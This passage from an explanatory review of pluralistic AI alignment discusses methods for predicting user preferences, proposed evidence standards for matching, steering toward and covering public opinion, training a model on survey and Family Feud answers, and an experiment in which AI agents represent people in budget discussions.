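It is unclear whether better language models make these methods work well. Ryan and colleagues tried SynthesizeMe on seven models from the Qwen, GPT and Gemini families, and it improved accuracy in 12 of 14 tests. Without any user information, Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted 68.1% of Chatbot Arena choices, about as well as the 8-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model. SynthesizeMe lowered Gemini's accuracy to 66.4%. Ryan and colleagues note that Google may have trained Gemini on this public dataset. On PRISM, none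 of the seven models exceeded 59%, even with a SynthesizeMe prompt. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current one might infer more from the same prompt.

Another option is to state the disputed value directly in the prompt, for instance by telling the model that the user wants religious advice. This works only if the model can still follow such requests, and Dierking and colleagues found that preference training can weaken this ability when it pushes a model toward one side.

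### What outsiders can tell about deployed chatbots

None of these comparisons tested the reward model behind a commercial chatbot. Ziems and colleagues write that most users have relatively little control over how developers build language models, although some products let users tailor responses, for example through a personal memory.

Such a memory may not help much with predicting preferences. Ryan and colleagues ran six tests of their imitation of ChatGPT's memory. It raised accuracy by 4.4 points in one test and by at most 1.4 points in two others, and lowered accuracy slightly in the remaining three. ChatGPT's actual memory may work better. But even a good memory feature would show only that the chatbot can use information about someone, not whether the developer trained it on one reward function or several.

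Developers can also ask the public for written principles, as Huang and colleagues did in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Wu and Bodhwani warn that a collective constitution may not preserve the full range of disagreement. People might all accept a principle such as "be respectful" and still disagree about which answers are respectful.

The 2022 InstructGPT paper shows what a developer can disclose. Ouyang and colleagues reported how many contractors they hired, how they chose them, how often the contractors agreed and how many judged each comparison. To assess a current chatbot, an outsider would need the same information, and would also need to know whether the developer kept disagreements between annotators or replaced them with a majority vote, whether the reward model received any information about the annotator, and which company rules or scoring rubrics could override people's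 choices.

### Standards of evidence for pluralism

These methods can be tested on more than how well they predict individual choices. The survey by Wu and Bodhwani, covering work available up to October 14, 2026, sets out the evidence required for each of the three pluralistic aims. Of the 70 works in the survey, 29 tested an aim against a defined group of people, and together they covered 38 combinations of aim and group. Eighteen combinations involved matching a population's distribution of answers, 16 involved steering a model toward a perspective, and four involved covering the range of reasonable views. Those four all used a whole population as their reference, so Wu and Bodhwani found no qualifying test of whether an answer covers the views held within a particular country or subgroup.

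A model that aims to cover the range of views needs two scores. Coverage is the share of supported views that the model's answer includes, and validity is the share of views in the answer that people support. If people support four views and the model presents three of them plus two that nobody supports, its coverage is 75% and its validity is 60%. A developer who measured only coverage could raise the score by making the model list every view it could generate.

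For steering, Wu and Bodhwani measure whether an instruction brings the model closer to the group it names:

$$\Delta_g=D(P_0,P_H^g)-D(P_{s=g},P_H^g).$$

$P_H^g$ is the distribution of answers in group $g$, $P_0$ is the model's distribution without the instruction, $P_{s=g}$ is its distribution with it, and $D$ is a measure of distance. Suppose 60% of a group supports a policy. The model supports it 50% of the time by default, and 90% of the time when told to answer as a member of the group. The instruction moved the model in the right direction, but the model's distance from the group grew from 0.1 to 0.3, so $\Delta_g$ is −0.2. The model exaggerated the group's view, as language models did when researchers asked them to imitate survey respondents. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend including questions on which groups agree, since a faithful model should hardly change its answers to those.

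A single distance can also hide serious errors when the aim is to match a distribution. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, people choose three answers 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and a model chooses them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that 10% of people choose. In the earlier example of a model that swaps two groups' opinions, the distance is 0 for the whole population and 0.6 for each group. Wu and Bodhwani therefore ask researchers to report results for subgroups, with the number of people in each and the uncertainty of the estimates. They also ask researchers to explain how they obtained the model's distribution, because the probabilities a model assigns to answers, the answers it samples and the percentages it states when asked can all differ.

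### Training on the public's answers

Jo tested whether a model can learn to match a population's answers and carry this over to new questions. The main data were 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans. For each question, training compared the model's probability for every answer with the share of people who chose it, using the cross-entropy loss

$$-\sum_{v}P(v\mid x)\,\log Q(v\mid x),$$

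where $P$ is the public's distribution and $Q$ the model's. This loss is lowest when the two distributions are identical. If 54% of people call education spending a top priority, the model does best by giving that answer a probability of 54%, so training has no reason to push it toward certainty.

The improvement described earlier, on unseen questions, came from training the small Llama-3.2 1B on 70% of the questions. Jo then collected more Pew data and trained the model on one topic at a time. In all but one case, this also improved the match on other topics. Some of the largest improvements were on related topics, such as trust in institutions after training on politics.

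The model may have learned something about how Americans' opinions are related. But part of the improvement could come from learning to spread its answers more widely, which training on any topic could teach. Some of the original error came from overconfidence, since a single temperature adjustment reduced it. Comparing the results with a temperature-adjusted model on each new topic would help separate the two explanations.

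Open-ended answers were much harder to match. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as what people read besides books, and trained on a tenth of them. On unseen questions, the average total variation distance between the model's answers and people's fell by only 0.07, to 0.67, where 1 means no overlap. The share of questions where none of the model's answers matched a human answer fell from about 30% to 20%.

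The survey training also made the model less accurate on a general knowledge test, while the *Family Feud* training made it more accurate but worse at creative writing; it left about one story in three unfinished and told jokes without their punchlines. A larger model might avoid these problems. Jo did not test how well the model matched particular groups within the public.

### AI representatives

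In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered experiment that asked 746 Americans to divide a budget among four priorities for AI safety. Each participant tried three procedures in random order. In one, participants discussed the budget themselves with four AI agents playing other people. In another, an agent interviewed each participant and then represented them in such a discussion. In the third, a single AI model interviewed each participant and wrote the budget alone.

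Participants' average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.6 for taking part themselves, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single model. Representatives closed about half of the gap between the single model and direct participation on this scale, and 68% of it on a longer satisfaction questionnaire. Participants rated representatives slightly lower than direct participation on procedural fairness, but the difference was not significant.

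Satisfaction with a procedure doesn't show that its outcome represents people well. In 5,947 discussions with simulated people, agents had more influence on the final budget if they spoke later, ran on Claude Opus 5 instead of another model, or were instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Stating a preferred budget in numbers also helped, though exaggerating it helped less than stating it plainly. Someone with a better agent or a shrewder prompt could therefore have more influence on the outcome than other people.

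The others in each discussion were always AI agents, so the experiment did not test how people with conflicting views would judge a budget their representatives negotiated. When Anthis and colleagues asked participants to compare having a representative with talking to other people directly, participants were evenly split.
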